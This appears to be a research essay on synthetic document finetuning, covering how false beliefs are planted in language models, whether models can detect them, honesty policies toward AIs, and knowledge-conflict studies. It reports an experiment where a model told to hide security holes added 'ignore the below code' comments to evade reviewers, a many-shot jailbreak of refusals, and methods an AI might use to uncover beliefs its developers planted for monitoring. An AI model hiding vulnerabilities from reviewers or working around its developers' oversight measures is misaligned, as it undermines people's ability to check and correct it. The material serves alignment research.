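*Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin et al., 2025) describes several legitimate reasons for developers and safety researchers to plant false beliefs in a model. Some researchers deliberately train models to have bad goals so that they can study how such goals arise, which may require the model to hold particular beliefs about itself. Developers might also give a model false beliefs about how they monitor it, so that a model with bad goals would find the monitoring harder to evade. Making the model unsure of the truth may be enough for that purpose.

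Another use is to overwrite dangerous knowledge. Wang and colleagues trained models on false information about making ricin, methamphetamine and Molotov cocktails, and about breaking into a high-security biological laboratory. The models refused to help when asked directly. The researchers then got past these refusals with a very long prompt full of examples, and the models almost always gave the false information instead of the true information. One model explained how to make a Molotov cocktail from orange juice, baking soda and crushed mint.

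Planted beliefs can also serve as traps. In another experiment, a system prompt told a model to hide security holes in the code it wrote. The researchers had trained the model to believe that human reviewers always skip code marked with a comment such as "ignore the below code". The model sometimes added these comments, which could have led reviewers to the holes. When the researchers showed the model the true and false accounts side by side, it recognised that the claim about reviewers was false, but it still acted on the claim when writing code. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found that synthetic document finetuning (SDF) often implants genuine beliefs, but not always. Putting the claim in the system prompt also worked, so the training wasn't necessary here.

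### A low share overall and a high share in one subject

These purposes give developers reasons to plant falsehoods about poisons, weapons and their own security, but not about the length of the Danube. So even if an AI knows roughly how many of its supplied beliefs are false, it should also consider a belief's subject when deciding how much to doubt it.

Suppose developers give an AI 10,000 claims, of which 100 are deliberately false and the rest are true. Of the 200 claims about poisons, 80 are false. The AI knows these totals but not which claims are false. It then finds a document that contradicts one of the claims and is ten times as likely to exist if that claim is false as if it is true.

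| Subject of the claim | Claims supplied | False claims | Credence before the document | Credence after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisons | 200 | 80 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Everything else | 9,800 | 20 | 0.998 | 0.98 |
| All subjects together | 10,000 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

The odds that a claim about poisons is true start at 120 to 80, or 1.5. The document divides these odds by ten, to 0.15, which is a credence of 0.13. The AI should therefore think the claim is probably false, but the same kind of document should barely change its beliefs about rivers. If it used the figure for all subjects combined, it would trust its beliefs about poisons far too much and its other beliefs slightly too little.

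Learning that developers supplied a belief can raise or lower confidence in it. Suppose an AI has 2,000 beliefs about poisons and can't tell which ones its developers supplied. It absorbed 1,800 of them, all true, and developers supplied the other 200, of which 80 are false. Its credence in any one of the 2,000 should be 0.96, but should fall to 0.60 if it learns that developers supplied that belief. On other subjects, supplied beliefs might be right 99.8 percent of the time, while absorbed beliefs might be far more numerous and wrong 5 percent of the time. Learning that developers supplied a belief on one of these subjects should raise the AI's credence in it from about 0.95 to 0.998.

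Developers may be able to disclose a good deal without spoiling their plans. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden suggests telling models that some of what they learned about dangerous topics or their own circumstances is false, without revealing which parts. He doesn't count this as deception, and he thinks the resulting uncertainty would provide most of the safety benefit. That is plausible for poisons, since someone who knows only that 40 percent of a recipe book is wrong can't tell which recipes to trust. An AI in this position can lower its confidence but can't recover the truth that way, which is why Vavova's principle requires people to revise only as far as they can.

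The disclosure would work less well if false beliefs about one subject damaged what the model knew about related subjects. Wang and colleagues found no drop in college chemistry scores after they taught models false information about ricin and methamphetamine, though they say the question needs more research.

### Promising to be honest

Behavioural testing causes a wider problem, because researchers test models in many invented situations, which can be about anything. A model that knows this could reasonably doubt any surprising thing its developers say, even when it is true and important. Gemini 3 may have shown a mild form of this doubt when it treated a real newsletter as fiction. Wang and colleagues warn that widespread use of SDF could also reduce models' trust in people. They recommend that a company using it on a widely available model tell both the model and the public.

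In a post for Redwood Research, Finnveden proposes three policies that would let companies keep testing. One is never to deceive AIs about deals, such as an offer of payment for revealing that their goals differ from people's. Another is to choose a string of text and never lie to a model when that string is present. The third is to compensate AIs for harm they suffer by helping people, especially if someone deceived them. He wants AIs with the wrong goals to cooperate with people instead of fighting them, but an AI won't accept an offer that it thinks is another test.

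Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns this into rules for an imaginary company, MAGMA. The company promises not to deceive a model with anything between two special tags. It strips the tags from users' messages, logs each authorised use and publishes a quarterly report. The promise has two exceptions. The tags may appear beside false statements in pretraining data, where people will be discussing the policy, and the company may test some models with false tagged statements if it has trained them to expect this. Most true statements would carry no tags, so a model shouldn't treat missing tags as a sign of deception.

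The value of the tags depends almost entirely on how rarely they accompany lies. Suppose 99 of every 100 offers a model sees are tests. If half of the genuine offers and one in a thousand tests carry the tags, a tagged offer has about a 0.83 chance of being genuine. If carelessness or theft raises the rate for tests to one in twenty, the chance falls to 0.09.

On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Being honest with AIs* made a similar objection, that millions of people would use the string to lie once they heard of it. The reply was that companies can filter it out of ordinary users' messages. This is a good answer for a chatbot run on the company's own computers, but not for a model that anyone can download. Another reader argued that promises need enforcement, and said they wouldn't lend a million dollars on good faith even to their most honest friends. A company that broke a public promise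 would lose some of its reputation, but that may not be enough protection for an AI that gave up something important.

A third reader thought that AIs can't really consent to cooperate with their creators, because a developer controls what a model learns and can restart its training until it gets the model it wants. Parents can't try out several versions of a child. The reader suggested that groups committed to never building AI could act as neutral arbiters. Arbiters could also help show a model that a company's honesty policy is real, since a company that can plant beliefs can plant a belief in its own policy. Finnveden and Forethought hope that advanced models will recognise years of public discussion of a policy as too extensive to fake. They may, but Wang and colleagues found that machine-written documents were roughly as effective as real ones at teaching models about recent events,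 and sometimes more effective.

The companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns against building superintelligent AI, argues in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* that an AI indifferent to people probably wouldn't value keeping a promise for its own sake. This is a strong objection to letting such an AI become more powerful in return for a promise, but a weaker objection to being honest with it, because a company could also use the tags to tell a model that a strange situation is real without asking for anything in return.

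None of these rules fits planted beliefs very well. A model can check whether a sentence has tags around it, but it can't do this for a belief in its weights. Forethought tentatively suggests that a company should train in only beliefs that it could acceptably have stated to a model that didn't know the honesty policy. That would rule out planting a belief in a fake deal but still allow false beliefs about ricin. Forethought says it is very uncertain about this part.

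Anthropic has not gone as far as either proposal. It says in the constitution that it cares about being honest with Claude, but is still working out how to balance this against testing Claude in artificial scenarios. It hopes to find ways to help Claude trust it "when it counts".

### Where an AI's own findings come from

Beliefs that an AI acquires itself can have equally irrelevant causes. The wording of a user's question affects which pages a search returns, and the pages' popularity may affect their order. In the experiment by Schuster and colleagues, models changed their answers because a table appeared twice. An AI that doubts a belief because a company chose it, but doesn't doubt one that it owes to a search ranking, is applying Vavova's test inconsistently.

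Some of these influences are harmless. If an AI reads a large trial only because a user happened to mention it, the trial is as informative as if the AI had spent a week looking for it. Dworkin's advice to count it as luck is right here, because luck affected only whether the AI found the evidence, not how it interpreted it. The trial would be less informative if the user had gone through twenty and mentioned only the one that suited them.

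Cohen couldn't go back and attend Harvard to see what he would have believed, but an operator can give ten copies of a model the same question and show each copy the search results in a different order. If six copies conclude that a drug is safe and four that it isn't, at least four are wrong, and no copy has an independent reason to think that it saw the best order. All ten should then be much less confident than the pages alone would make them. If all ten agree, the order probably made little difference, but they may still share a mistake from their training.

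To find such a mistake, the AI needs a person or another model without the suspect belief to read the evidence. The participant with the puppy could show the pet therapy data to a friend who never watched the video. An AI that suspects its developers of planting a belief about a drug could send the trial reports to another company's model and ask what it concludes from them, without mentioning its own belief.

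## Can a model tell which beliefs were planted, and do they give way to evidence?

If an AI could recognise planted beliefs by examining its own beliefs, it wouldn't need to consult another company's model about a suspect one. Planted beliefs might be weaker than its other beliefs or contradict them, or the AI might drop them when questioned. Researchers have looked for such signs by planting false beliefs in models and trying to dislodge them.

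### How to plant a belief

Most cakes bake at about 350°F. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, made a model believe that professional bakers use 450°F. They used synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which has four steps:

1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, with reasons for it and some of its consequences.
2. Have a language model list kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles, then think of particular documents of each kind, write them and revise them.
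3. Put the same short marker at the start of every document, and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
4. Train the model to predict all this text, as in pretraining, but not to predict the marker.

For each claim, Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 machine-written documents of roughly 400 words, which cost about $80. The description in the first step settles questions that the bare claim leaves open, such as whether the length of a year would also change if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square. The marker and the web pages stop the model from bringing up cakes at every opportunity. It learns to do so mainly when it sees the marker, but it still holds the belief when the marker is absent.

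A model trained on 40,000 paraphrases of the description answered direct questions about the claim roughly as well as one trained on 40,000 varied documents. But the model trained on varied documents was much more likely to use the claim when reasoning about other things.

Slocum and colleagues planted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They sorted the claims by how strongly each conflicted with what the model had already learned.

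| Kind of claim | What it conflicts with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Nothing in the training data | President Trump dropped his April 2025 tariff plan within days |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | News reports in the training data | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022 |
| Subtle | Specialist knowledge | Children dream only in black and white until they are three or four |
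| Egregious | Basic knowledge of the world | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

The researchers compared SDF with prompting and AlphaEdit. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts per claim, and the researchers kept the most effective. AlphaEdit is a form of model editing that targets the weights linking two ideas, such as baking a cake and 350°F.

### Whether the model uses the belief

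A model might have learned only to repeat a sentence about cakes, so Slocum and colleagues measured *belief depth*, which is how closely a planted belief behaves like ordinary knowledge. They first tested whether models used the belief when nobody mentioned it. They asked models to write software for a smart oven, describe the safety rules of a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run.

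SDF and prompting passed this test for most claims, though the egregious ones often failed to influence practical tasks. AlphaEdit mostly failed, because it could change one consequence of a claim without producing a coherent belief. Some of the SDF beliefs affected answers on distantly related topics. A model that had learned the inverse cube law changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Another had learned that traders unconsciously favour prices based on the Fibonacci sequence, and it advised a university to add neuroscience to its finance degree, citing researchers who don't exist. Models that had read the false documents only in English gave the same false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

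Other researchers have found that SDF beliefs spread less. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, planting information about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses changed models' attitudes on directly related questions, but not on loosely related ones or in practical tasks. *From Style to Facts*, a study of Google's Gemini 1.5 models, found that the models struggled to use newly trained facts in multi-step reasoning and learned facts better from questions and answers than from articles. Slocum and colleagues refined their recipe by testing it repeatedly on Llama 3 70B, which may partly explain their better results.

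A model can also hold a belief that doesn't affect its behaviour. In early experiments for *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), models reliably stated a planted belief when asked but often didn't act on it in other tasks. The beliefs were about which behaviours some authority rewards, so a model could accept one without seeking the reward.

### What happens to neighbouring beliefs

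If SDF changed one belief but not related ones, the related beliefs would contradict it, and a careful model might detect the conflict. Experiments on two small Llama models suggest that SDF does sometimes leave related beliefs unchanged. The experiments used a *probe*, a simple classifier that estimates whether a model treats a statement as true from its *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing the statement. After training on the false baking advice, the probe's average score for that advice rose from 0.27 to 0.80 in a 3-billion-parameter model and from 0.09 to 0.47 in an 8-billion-parameter one. The average for claims that the advice made more likely also rose in the smaller model, from 0.48 to 0.75, but stayed at about 0.46 in the larger one. When the planted claim was that arithmetic gives different results in different places, related beliefs moved in the expected direction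 in both models.

A strong earlier belief resists a planted one. Slocum and colleagues asked the original Llama model to choose between each false claim and the truth, and recorded the probability it gave to the false answer. On most of their measures, this probability explained nearly 60 percent of the variation in how well SDF worked. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, predicted the results less well. More training can overcome some of the resistance. Plausible claims usually took hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, while further documents continued to strengthen belief in egregious ones.

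Strong beliefs about related questions seem to be less resistant to change. In the probe experiments, related beliefs that started near 0 or 1 moved further than those that started near 0.5. This is partly because a belief that starts at 0.05 has more room to rise than one that starts at 0.5, so the result doesn't show that confidence makes beliefs easier to change.

Planting a falsehood may also blur a model's distinction between true and false statements in general. In the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's average scores for obvious truths and obvious falsehoods were 0.88 apart before training and about 0.73 apart afterwards. But training the same model on mathematics problems narrowed the gap almost as much, so the gap may have narrowed because the text was unfamiliar, not because it was false.

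Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including places and substances the researchers had invented, such as the Ondari River. Models trained with SDF on a single false claim largely lost the ability to tell real things from invented ones, although their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed. A model with this problem would have trouble noticing that one of its beliefs was false and had been planted.

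### Whether the belief survives a challenge

Slocum and colleagues next told their models that they had just been finetuned on something false, and asked them to answer from common sense and first principles. The model with the planted belief about Kansas still answered that the amendment had passed, 52 percent to 48. A model given the same story only in its system prompt correctly answered that voters had defeated the amendment.

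They also had Claude argue against each planted belief over four turns of conversation. Models with prompted beliefs often abandoned them. After several rounds, the model with the Kansas story in its system prompt admitted that the story didn't make sense. The SDF model answered every objection with more of the planted story, such as unexpectedly high turnout in rural counties. Some SDF models tried to persuade Claude that the planted belief was true.

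Egregious beliefs were much more fragile, and the model expressed some of them in one setting but not in another. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but when Slocum and colleagues showed it a text asserting that law and asked what was false, it identified the law. It did slightly better at this when the researchers told it that a different model had written the text. An AI could therefore find some of its worst planted beliefs by writing down its answer and then reviewing it for false claims.

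Longer reasoning had almost no effect on planted beliefs in a test by Slocum and colleagues. They planted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason at length before it answers, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), beyond which it only repeated itself. It changed sides while reasoning in at most 10 percent of cases. In one answer about cakes, it noted that 350°F is common advice but still chose the planted figure of 450°F. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training in reasoning may not teach models to question what they firmly believe. Newer models might do better because they can reason usefully for far longer. Larger models held the planted beliefs at least as firmly as smaller ones.

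To test whether the models were only pretending to believe the false claims, Slocum and colleagues invented situations in which acting on a false claim would hurt someone. A model told to pretend that the claim was true often stopped pretending. For subtle claims and for events before the knowledge cutoff, the SDF models were much more likely to keep giving the false answer. This is good evidence of belief, and it shows why planting a plausible falsehood in a widely used model could be dangerous.

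### Whether the model knows better inside

A model could defend a claim in conversation while representing it internally as false. To test for this, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on 200 statements about ordinary subjects, half of them true, and applied it to the planted claims. Whether the claims were planted by synthetic document finetuning (SDF) or by prompting, the probe usually classified them as true and the real facts as false, except when the claims were egregious. But models had abandoned the prompted beliefs when questioned, so passing this test is only weak evidence that a model believes something.

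They then made the test harder. They planted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller Llama model, added 20 subjects on which they had planted nothing, and trained probes to find the falsehoods. They trained each probe on 59 of the subjects and tested it on the remaining one. Because some of the planted claims were true, a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting which claims came from machine-written documents.

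These probes detected most of the planted falsehoods, including the subtle and egregious ones. They missed every claim about events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five about events shortly before it. When the researchers left the planted true claims out of the training, the probes could also use traces of machine-written text. They then detected more of the claims about events before the cutoff but still missed all the claims about later events.

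Even when a probe succeeds, it may not be detecting disbelief. Slocum and colleagues found that one probe relied partly on patterns associated with false statements, such as conspiracy theories, and with "what if" scenarios. But it also relied on a pattern associated with things being normal. The machine-written documents contain unusually many words for surprise because they repeatedly present the claim as unexpected but true, so the probe may have detected that style of writing instead of any doubt in the model.

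Sutradhar and Roger used a different tool, the *Jacobian lens*, which translates a model's activations partway through its calculations into words it is inclined to produce. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "mistaken" came up while a model processed an answer that relied on a false claim. In the original model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, these words came up strongly. In models that had gone through SDF, they still came up for false claims in general, but not for the one false claim that the model had trained on. A model that used this signal to check its beliefs would therefore find nothing wrong with the planted one.

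### Documents succeed where arguments fail

The SDF models resisted arguments against their planted beliefs but often dropped those beliefs after reading documents that contradicted them. Slocum and colleagues set a model up as an agent with a search tool, asked it about the planted claim, and supplied a search result that fully explained the truth. The model became much less likely to give the false answer. Pointing out that the claim contradicted other known facts had little effect. Models would reply that the matter required "a nuanced understanding" and keep the belief.

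This is less reassuring than it looks for an AI with false supplied beliefs, because the same experiment also worked in reverse. When the original model, with nothing planted in it, received a search result supporting a falsehood, it usually adopted the falsehood about as readily as the SDF models had accepted the truth. So the SDF models hadn't recognised their beliefs as planted or judged the new evidence to be better. They accepted the document because it was detailed and authoritative, and would have done the same if it had been wrong.

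The document's influence depended on how it reached the model. Text in a system prompt had the least influence, text from a user had more if the user sounded authoritative, and pages returned by the search tool had the most. Gemini showed the same preference for search results when Karpathy tried to convince it what year it was. A developer who wants a planted belief to last therefore has to control what the model can read, and Slocum and colleagues say this would matter for agents working on their own.

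A belief placed in a prompt is normally easier to dislodge than one instilled by training, but researchers can narrow the difference. Sutradhar and Roger trained a single model on documents about thousands of claims, with each document preceded by a tag stating its claim, so that the model would learn to believe whatever the tag contained. They then tested it on new claims. In one test, the tag stated that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and the user asked for help with a travel guide. On simple questions, the original model acted on the tagged claim without citing the tag 9 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent after training on 10,000 claims.

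These beliefs were still weaker than those from ordinary SDF. When a user insisted twice that reliable sources contradicted the claim, the model gave it up more often than a model that had gone through SDF on that claim. The largest model tested had 27 billion parameters. Sutradhar and Roger expect that more capable models could be harder to convince, because they know more and may be better at introspection.

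### Whether models remember their sources

To recheck everything its developers had supplied, a model would need some record of where its beliefs came from.

Models can at least learn different amounts from different sources. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) gave famous people meaningless aliases. One training document might state that "xyz" is Cleopatra, and another might pair a question about what xyz did with the answer "queen". Each statement about an alias began with one of two random strings, which stood for two sources. The first source's statements always matched the answers in the other documents, and the second's never did.

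The researchers then trained the model on new statements from both sources about new people, with no questions that could reveal which statements were right. The model absorbed more from the source that had been reliable. The difference was small but consistent, and it grew with model size, becoming noticeable at 1 billion parameters. The model had learned to favor the reliable source through ordinary training, without being told to.

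As an exception, when Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model directly who an alias referred to, it did best on aliases from a third source it hadn't seen before, which they couldn't explain. The sources in their experiment were also far easier to tell apart than real ones, because each had its own label and, in the main version, was either always right or always wrong.

Slocum and colleagues found no similar effect in SDF. They rewrote their documents so that the people and institutions in them were famous, invented, or missing, and the model believed the claim equally in each case. They also tried beginning every document with a warning that someone had inserted it into training data to make language models believe something false. This weakened egregious beliefs but had little or no effect on the rest. The original model could easily tell that such documents were untrustworthy if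 asked, but it didn't use that ability while training on them.

Slocum and colleagues also trained models on 40,000 paraphrases of an article explaining SDF before planting the false claims, but the models came to believe the claims just as strongly. By contrast, when they trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to *pretend* the false claims were true and then removed the instruction, the model went back to giving true answers, perhaps because it had learned to play a part rather than to believe the claims.

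So a model may learn less from a source that has misled it before, but this happens while it is learning and doesn't mean the model can later tell where a belief came from. If it learned a claim weakly because the source was unreliable, it may be left with only a weak belief, which looks the same as one it learned weakly because the claim was rare.

### Whether models remember when they learned something

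A record of when a model learned something would help it tell which beliefs were planted, because developers usually supply beliefs after pretraining. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, looked for such a record in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. They divided 16,000 people with aliases into six groups and trained the model on one group after another. They then averaged the model's activations for each group. Along one direction, the six averages lay roughly on a straight line in the order of training.

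A probe could tell whether an alias came from the first group or the last with more than 90 percent accuracy, even for aliases it hadn't been trained on. Neighbouring groups were harder to separate. After the researchers had trained the model 30 more times on all six groups mixed together, the probe was still right about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

After special training, the model could use this information itself. In a simpler version with two groups, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model to answer which stage of training an alias came from. It was right 79.8 percent of the time about aliases that weren't part of this extra training. They don't know whether a model can use the information without such training.

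The record is only a rough guide to when the model learned something. When the researchers trained the model on an old group again, that group moved to the most recent position, and training on a group 15 times instead of 5 also made it look more recent. The record was much poorer for particular sentences than for people. When both training stages covered the same people but used different questions about them, a probe could tell which stage a question came from only about 60 percent of the time, and further mixed training wiped out even that. This is a serious limitation for finding planted beliefs, because a model may have learned about a kidney drug in pretraining and need to identify the one claim about it that its developers added later.

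Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that a model that discovers one planted belief might be able to find others planted at the same time, and that developers could learn to make a planted belief look old. Nobody has yet demonstrated either.

### What introspection can find

The simplest way to find a planted belief was to ask the model. When Slocum and colleagues asked models whether they held any surprising or unconventional beliefs, the models often named the planted claim. This worked because the machine-written documents used to plant the claim repeatedly described it as surprising, so a more careful developer could prevent it by removing those words.

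When told that they had recently learned something false and asked what it was, models could also sometimes name it. One had learned a false story that an advisory committee unanimously approved Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. It replied that it couldn't be sure, but that ALS research was an area to be careful about, and mentioned Relyvrio's approval. However, models named the planted claim about as often when the researchers told them that what they had recently learned was *true*, so they had noticed that the subject came to mind easily, not that the claim was false.

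The marker and the ordinary web pages almost entirely removed this ability when the model had only one chance to answer, but it could do better when a second model questioned it over four turns. Models also don't seem to volunteer their doubts. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* used SDF without either precaution, and a search of all the models' outputs found no clear case of a model suspecting that a belief was planted.

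Training may shape what a model reports about the sources of its beliefs. Sutradhar and Roger rewarded their model for acting on a tagged claim without mentioning the tag, even in its reasoning. Afterwards, it mentioned the tag less often. They warn that it may have learned only not to mention where the claim came from, without believing the claim any more than before. An AI that can't recall being given a belief shouldn't take this as evidence that it worked the belief out itself.

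If planted beliefs are rare, even a fairly accurate signal would mostly flag beliefs that weren't planted. Suppose developers planted 100 of a model's 10,000 beliefs late in training, and the model can detect late beliefs with 90 percent accuracy. It will flag 90 of the planted beliefs, but also 990 of the other 9,900, so only one flagged belief in twelve will be planted. If the model already knows that developers planted ten of its twenty beliefs about a certain drug, the same signal will flag nine planted beliefs and only one other within that subject. In practice the signal would probably do worse in both cases, because developers also use the last stages of training to add true information about recent events.

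Introspection is least useful for detecting the planted beliefs that matter most. It can expose a claim that breaks the laws of physics, but few developers would want a model to believe such a claim outside an experiment. A company with something to gain would plant a plausible claim, such as that its new drug passed a trial last spring, and the strictest probes could not detect planted claims of that kind. A model that often brings up a drug unprompted has a reason to look up the trials, and it may be right to check even if they confirm its belief.

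## What do language models do when a document contradicts their training?

Looking up the trials helps a model only if it weighs what it finds sensibly against what it already believes. Researchers study this with a fairly standard experiment. They ask a model a question with no document, to find out what it believes. They then supply a document that supports a different answer and ask again. The model may keep its answer, switch to the document's or give a third. Many studies report a *memorization ratio*, which ignores third answers:

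memorization ratio = answers kept / (answers kept + answers switched)

If a model keeps its answer to 30 questions, switches to the document's answer on 60 and gives some other answer to 10, its ratio is 30/90, or about 33 percent.

No ratio is right in itself. An agent is *well calibrated* if its credences match how often it is right, so that about 80 percent of the answers it gives a credence of 0.8 are true. Suppose such an agent has a credence of p in its own answer, and documents of the kind it is reading are right with probability r. If the agent and the documents make unrelated mistakes, and no wrong answer is likelier than any other, then the odds on the document's answer against the agent's own are:

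r × (1 − p) to p × (1 − r)

The agent should therefore follow the document when r, the share of such documents that are right, is greater than p, its confidence in its own answer. If it is 80 percent sure and such documents are right 90 percent of the time, the odds are 0.18 to 0.08 in favor of the document, whose answer is more than twice as likely to be right. If it is 97 percent sure, the odds in favor of the document are only 0.027 to 0.097, so it should keep its own answer. A model that nearly always defers may be doing the right thing if it knows little and reads reliable documents.

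### From stubborn models to gullible ones

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) replaced one name with another in documents so that the text contradicted the model's training. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. Asked whom the United States had fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

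Their main model was a version of Google's T5 trained to answer questions from retrieved passages. Its memorization ratio was 29.5 percent on questions from that training, but only 1.5 percent on new questions whose answers had never appeared in it. On questions from the training, the ratio rose with model size, from under 15 percent at 60 million parameters to at least 50 percent at 11 billion.

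Longpre and colleagues kept the questions that the model answered correctly with the original passage, but they didn't first ask them without a passage. The model may therefore have had no answer of its own to the new questions, so the 1.5 percent doesn't show that it set aside what it had learned in training.

It was partly reasonable for the models to ignore passages, given their training. Models trained on less relevant passages, which often didn't contain the answer, later ignored passages more. In the terms above, they had learned that r was low. When Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the training and rewarded the model for following them, the ratio on familiar questions fell from 29.5 to 2.6 percent. Accuracy on new questions with genuine passages rose by about 7 points.

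Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that swapping names made the documents too easy to reject. Replacing "Washington D.C." with "London", for example, can produce a sentence in which London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. ChatGPT read that sentence and still answered Washington. So the researchers asked eight models to answer questions and give background for their answers. For each answer, they picked a different one of the same type and had ChatGPT write a passage from scratch to support it. One passage describes Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France and cites the French government's official website. The researchers dropped any question on which a model changed its answer after rereading its own background, since the model evidently had no firm belief.

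The models that had kept their answers when passages contained swapped names mostly changed them when the passages were fluent. The questions came from PopQA, which covers people, places and creative works, from the famous to the obscure. After reading two fluent passages against its answer and none for it, ChatGPT had a memorization ratio of 3.7 percent and GPT-4 one of 8.9 percent. GPT-4 had answered only 51 percent of PopQA correctly from memory, so a calibrated agent would often have deferred to the passages too. Xie and colleagues read 50 of the answers that models had kept. Most were either common sense that is hard to override or answers that the passage didn't directly contradict.

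They also gave the models one passage on each side. GPT-4's ratio rose to 65 percent, and to about 80 percent for the most popular subjects, which they call confirmation bias. That label seems too harsh. Two equally good passages on opposite sides cancel out, and an agent should then return to whichever answer it thought likelier beforehand. That would nearly always be its own, because any one rival name starts out much less likely. GPT-4 gave up its answer about a third of the time, which is too often by this standard. (The supporting passage was the model's own earlier background, so a preference for self-written text may also have played a part.)

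Some of the other results are harder to justify. With the same two passages, Google's PaLM 2 had a ratio of 39 percent when the supporting one came first and 72 percent when the opposing one did. An irrelevant passage should not change an agent's credences, but after reading one, ChatGPT gave its original answer only 10 percent of the time and mostly said it was uncertain. Llama 2 7B usually took an irrelevant answer from the passage.

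### Following documents when they are right

If every document in a test is false, a model can get a perfect score by ignoring them all, so *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) also counts the cases in which the document is right and the model is wrong. Its 1,294 questions cover drug doses, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places. Wu, Wu and Zou paired each question with a passage that contains the true answer, and with versions in which they distorted that answer by a controlled amount. They multiplied doses by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved dates by up to a century and changed names in three steps, for example from Bob Green to Rob Greene, then Bilgorn Grevalle, then Blob Lawnface.

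| Model | Followed the document when only the document was right | Followed the document when only the model was right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90% | 31% | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet | 88% | 40% | 48 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 86% | 49% | 37 |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 61% | 30 |
| Llama 3 | 79% | 53% | 26 |
| GPT-3.5 | 84% | 63% | 22 |

The last column is the best measure of judgment here. A model that accepted every document would score 0 on it, and so would one that ignored every document. Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted correct documents equally often, but GPT-4o accepted false ones about twice as often as Claude Opus did. Newer models have since replaced all six.

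Models adopted a document's answer less often the further it was from the truth. A calibrated agent would do the same, because "Miameme" is a less likely name for a city than "Fort Lauderdale". It would also consider how errors arise. Misplacing a decimal point is one way to get a dose wrong, so an agent has more reason to suspect a slip when the dose in a document is exactly ten times, or one tenth of, the dose it remembers.

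Models were also less likely to follow a document when they had been more confident in their own answer. Wu and colleagues measured this confidence by the probability a model gave to the words of its answer before it saw a document. A rise of 10 percentage points in that probability lowered the chance of following the document by between 1 and 4.5 points. An agent following the rule above would change its behaviour much more abruptly, at the point where p overtakes r. But the models' probabilities were too high to use as credences. Llama 3 gave its answers an average probability of 0.73 and was right 23 percent of the time, while GPT-4o averaged 0.68 and was right 47 percent of the time.

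A model's probabilities can still help decide between its memory and a document. For each question, Wu and colleagues took the model's probability for its answer from memory and its probability for its answer from the document. The two sets of probabilities had very different distributions, so the researchers ranked each probability within its own set and kept the answer with the higher rank. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5 to 75.4 percent. GPT-4o wrongly deferred to the document about two thirds less often, but it kept its own wrong answers about four times as often as before.

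Giving a model more documents can also help. With four additional retrieved documents, GPT-4o followed a false document 38 percent of the time instead of 58, and a correct one 87 percent of the time instead of 90. Claude Opus did not improve overall, because it followed correct documents much less often.

### Three regimes

The literature now had both stubborn and gullible models. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that researchers had been studying different situations without noticing. The paper divides them into three "regimes", each with its own main influence on whether a model follows the document:

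- *A document alone.* The model reads one document, and nothing prompts it to recall its own answer. What matters most is the document's quality, especially its coherence.
- *Open competition.* The model has already stated its answer, or has evidence for both answers in front of it. What matters most is how well it knows the fact.
- *A task that picks the source.* The instructions tell the model to use the document or its own knowledge, and this outweighs everything else.

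On this account, Longpre's models and Xie's were both given a single document, and they responded differently because Longpre's swapped names made the passage incoherent. When Xie's models were given mixed evidence, they seemed to stick to their training because the documents were then in open competition.

Jeripity Venkata tested five newer models on 450 PopQA questions. The "document" was a single false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer. The last column comes from a separate run on 100 questions.

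| Model | Document alone | After the model had stated its answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |

When told to use only the document, all five models followed it essentially every time. After stating its own answer, GPT-5.5 switched to the document's false answer for 95 percent of obscure subjects and 71 percent of famous ones. That difference is in the right direction, because a model is more likely to be right about a famous film.

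In another version of the test, the user only told the model its earlier answer. GPT-5.5 then followed the document 98 percent of the time, whether that answer had been right or wrong. A calibrated agent would have kept its right answers more often than its wrong ones. Llama did this, switching on 83 percent of the questions it had got wrong and 57 percent of those it had got right.

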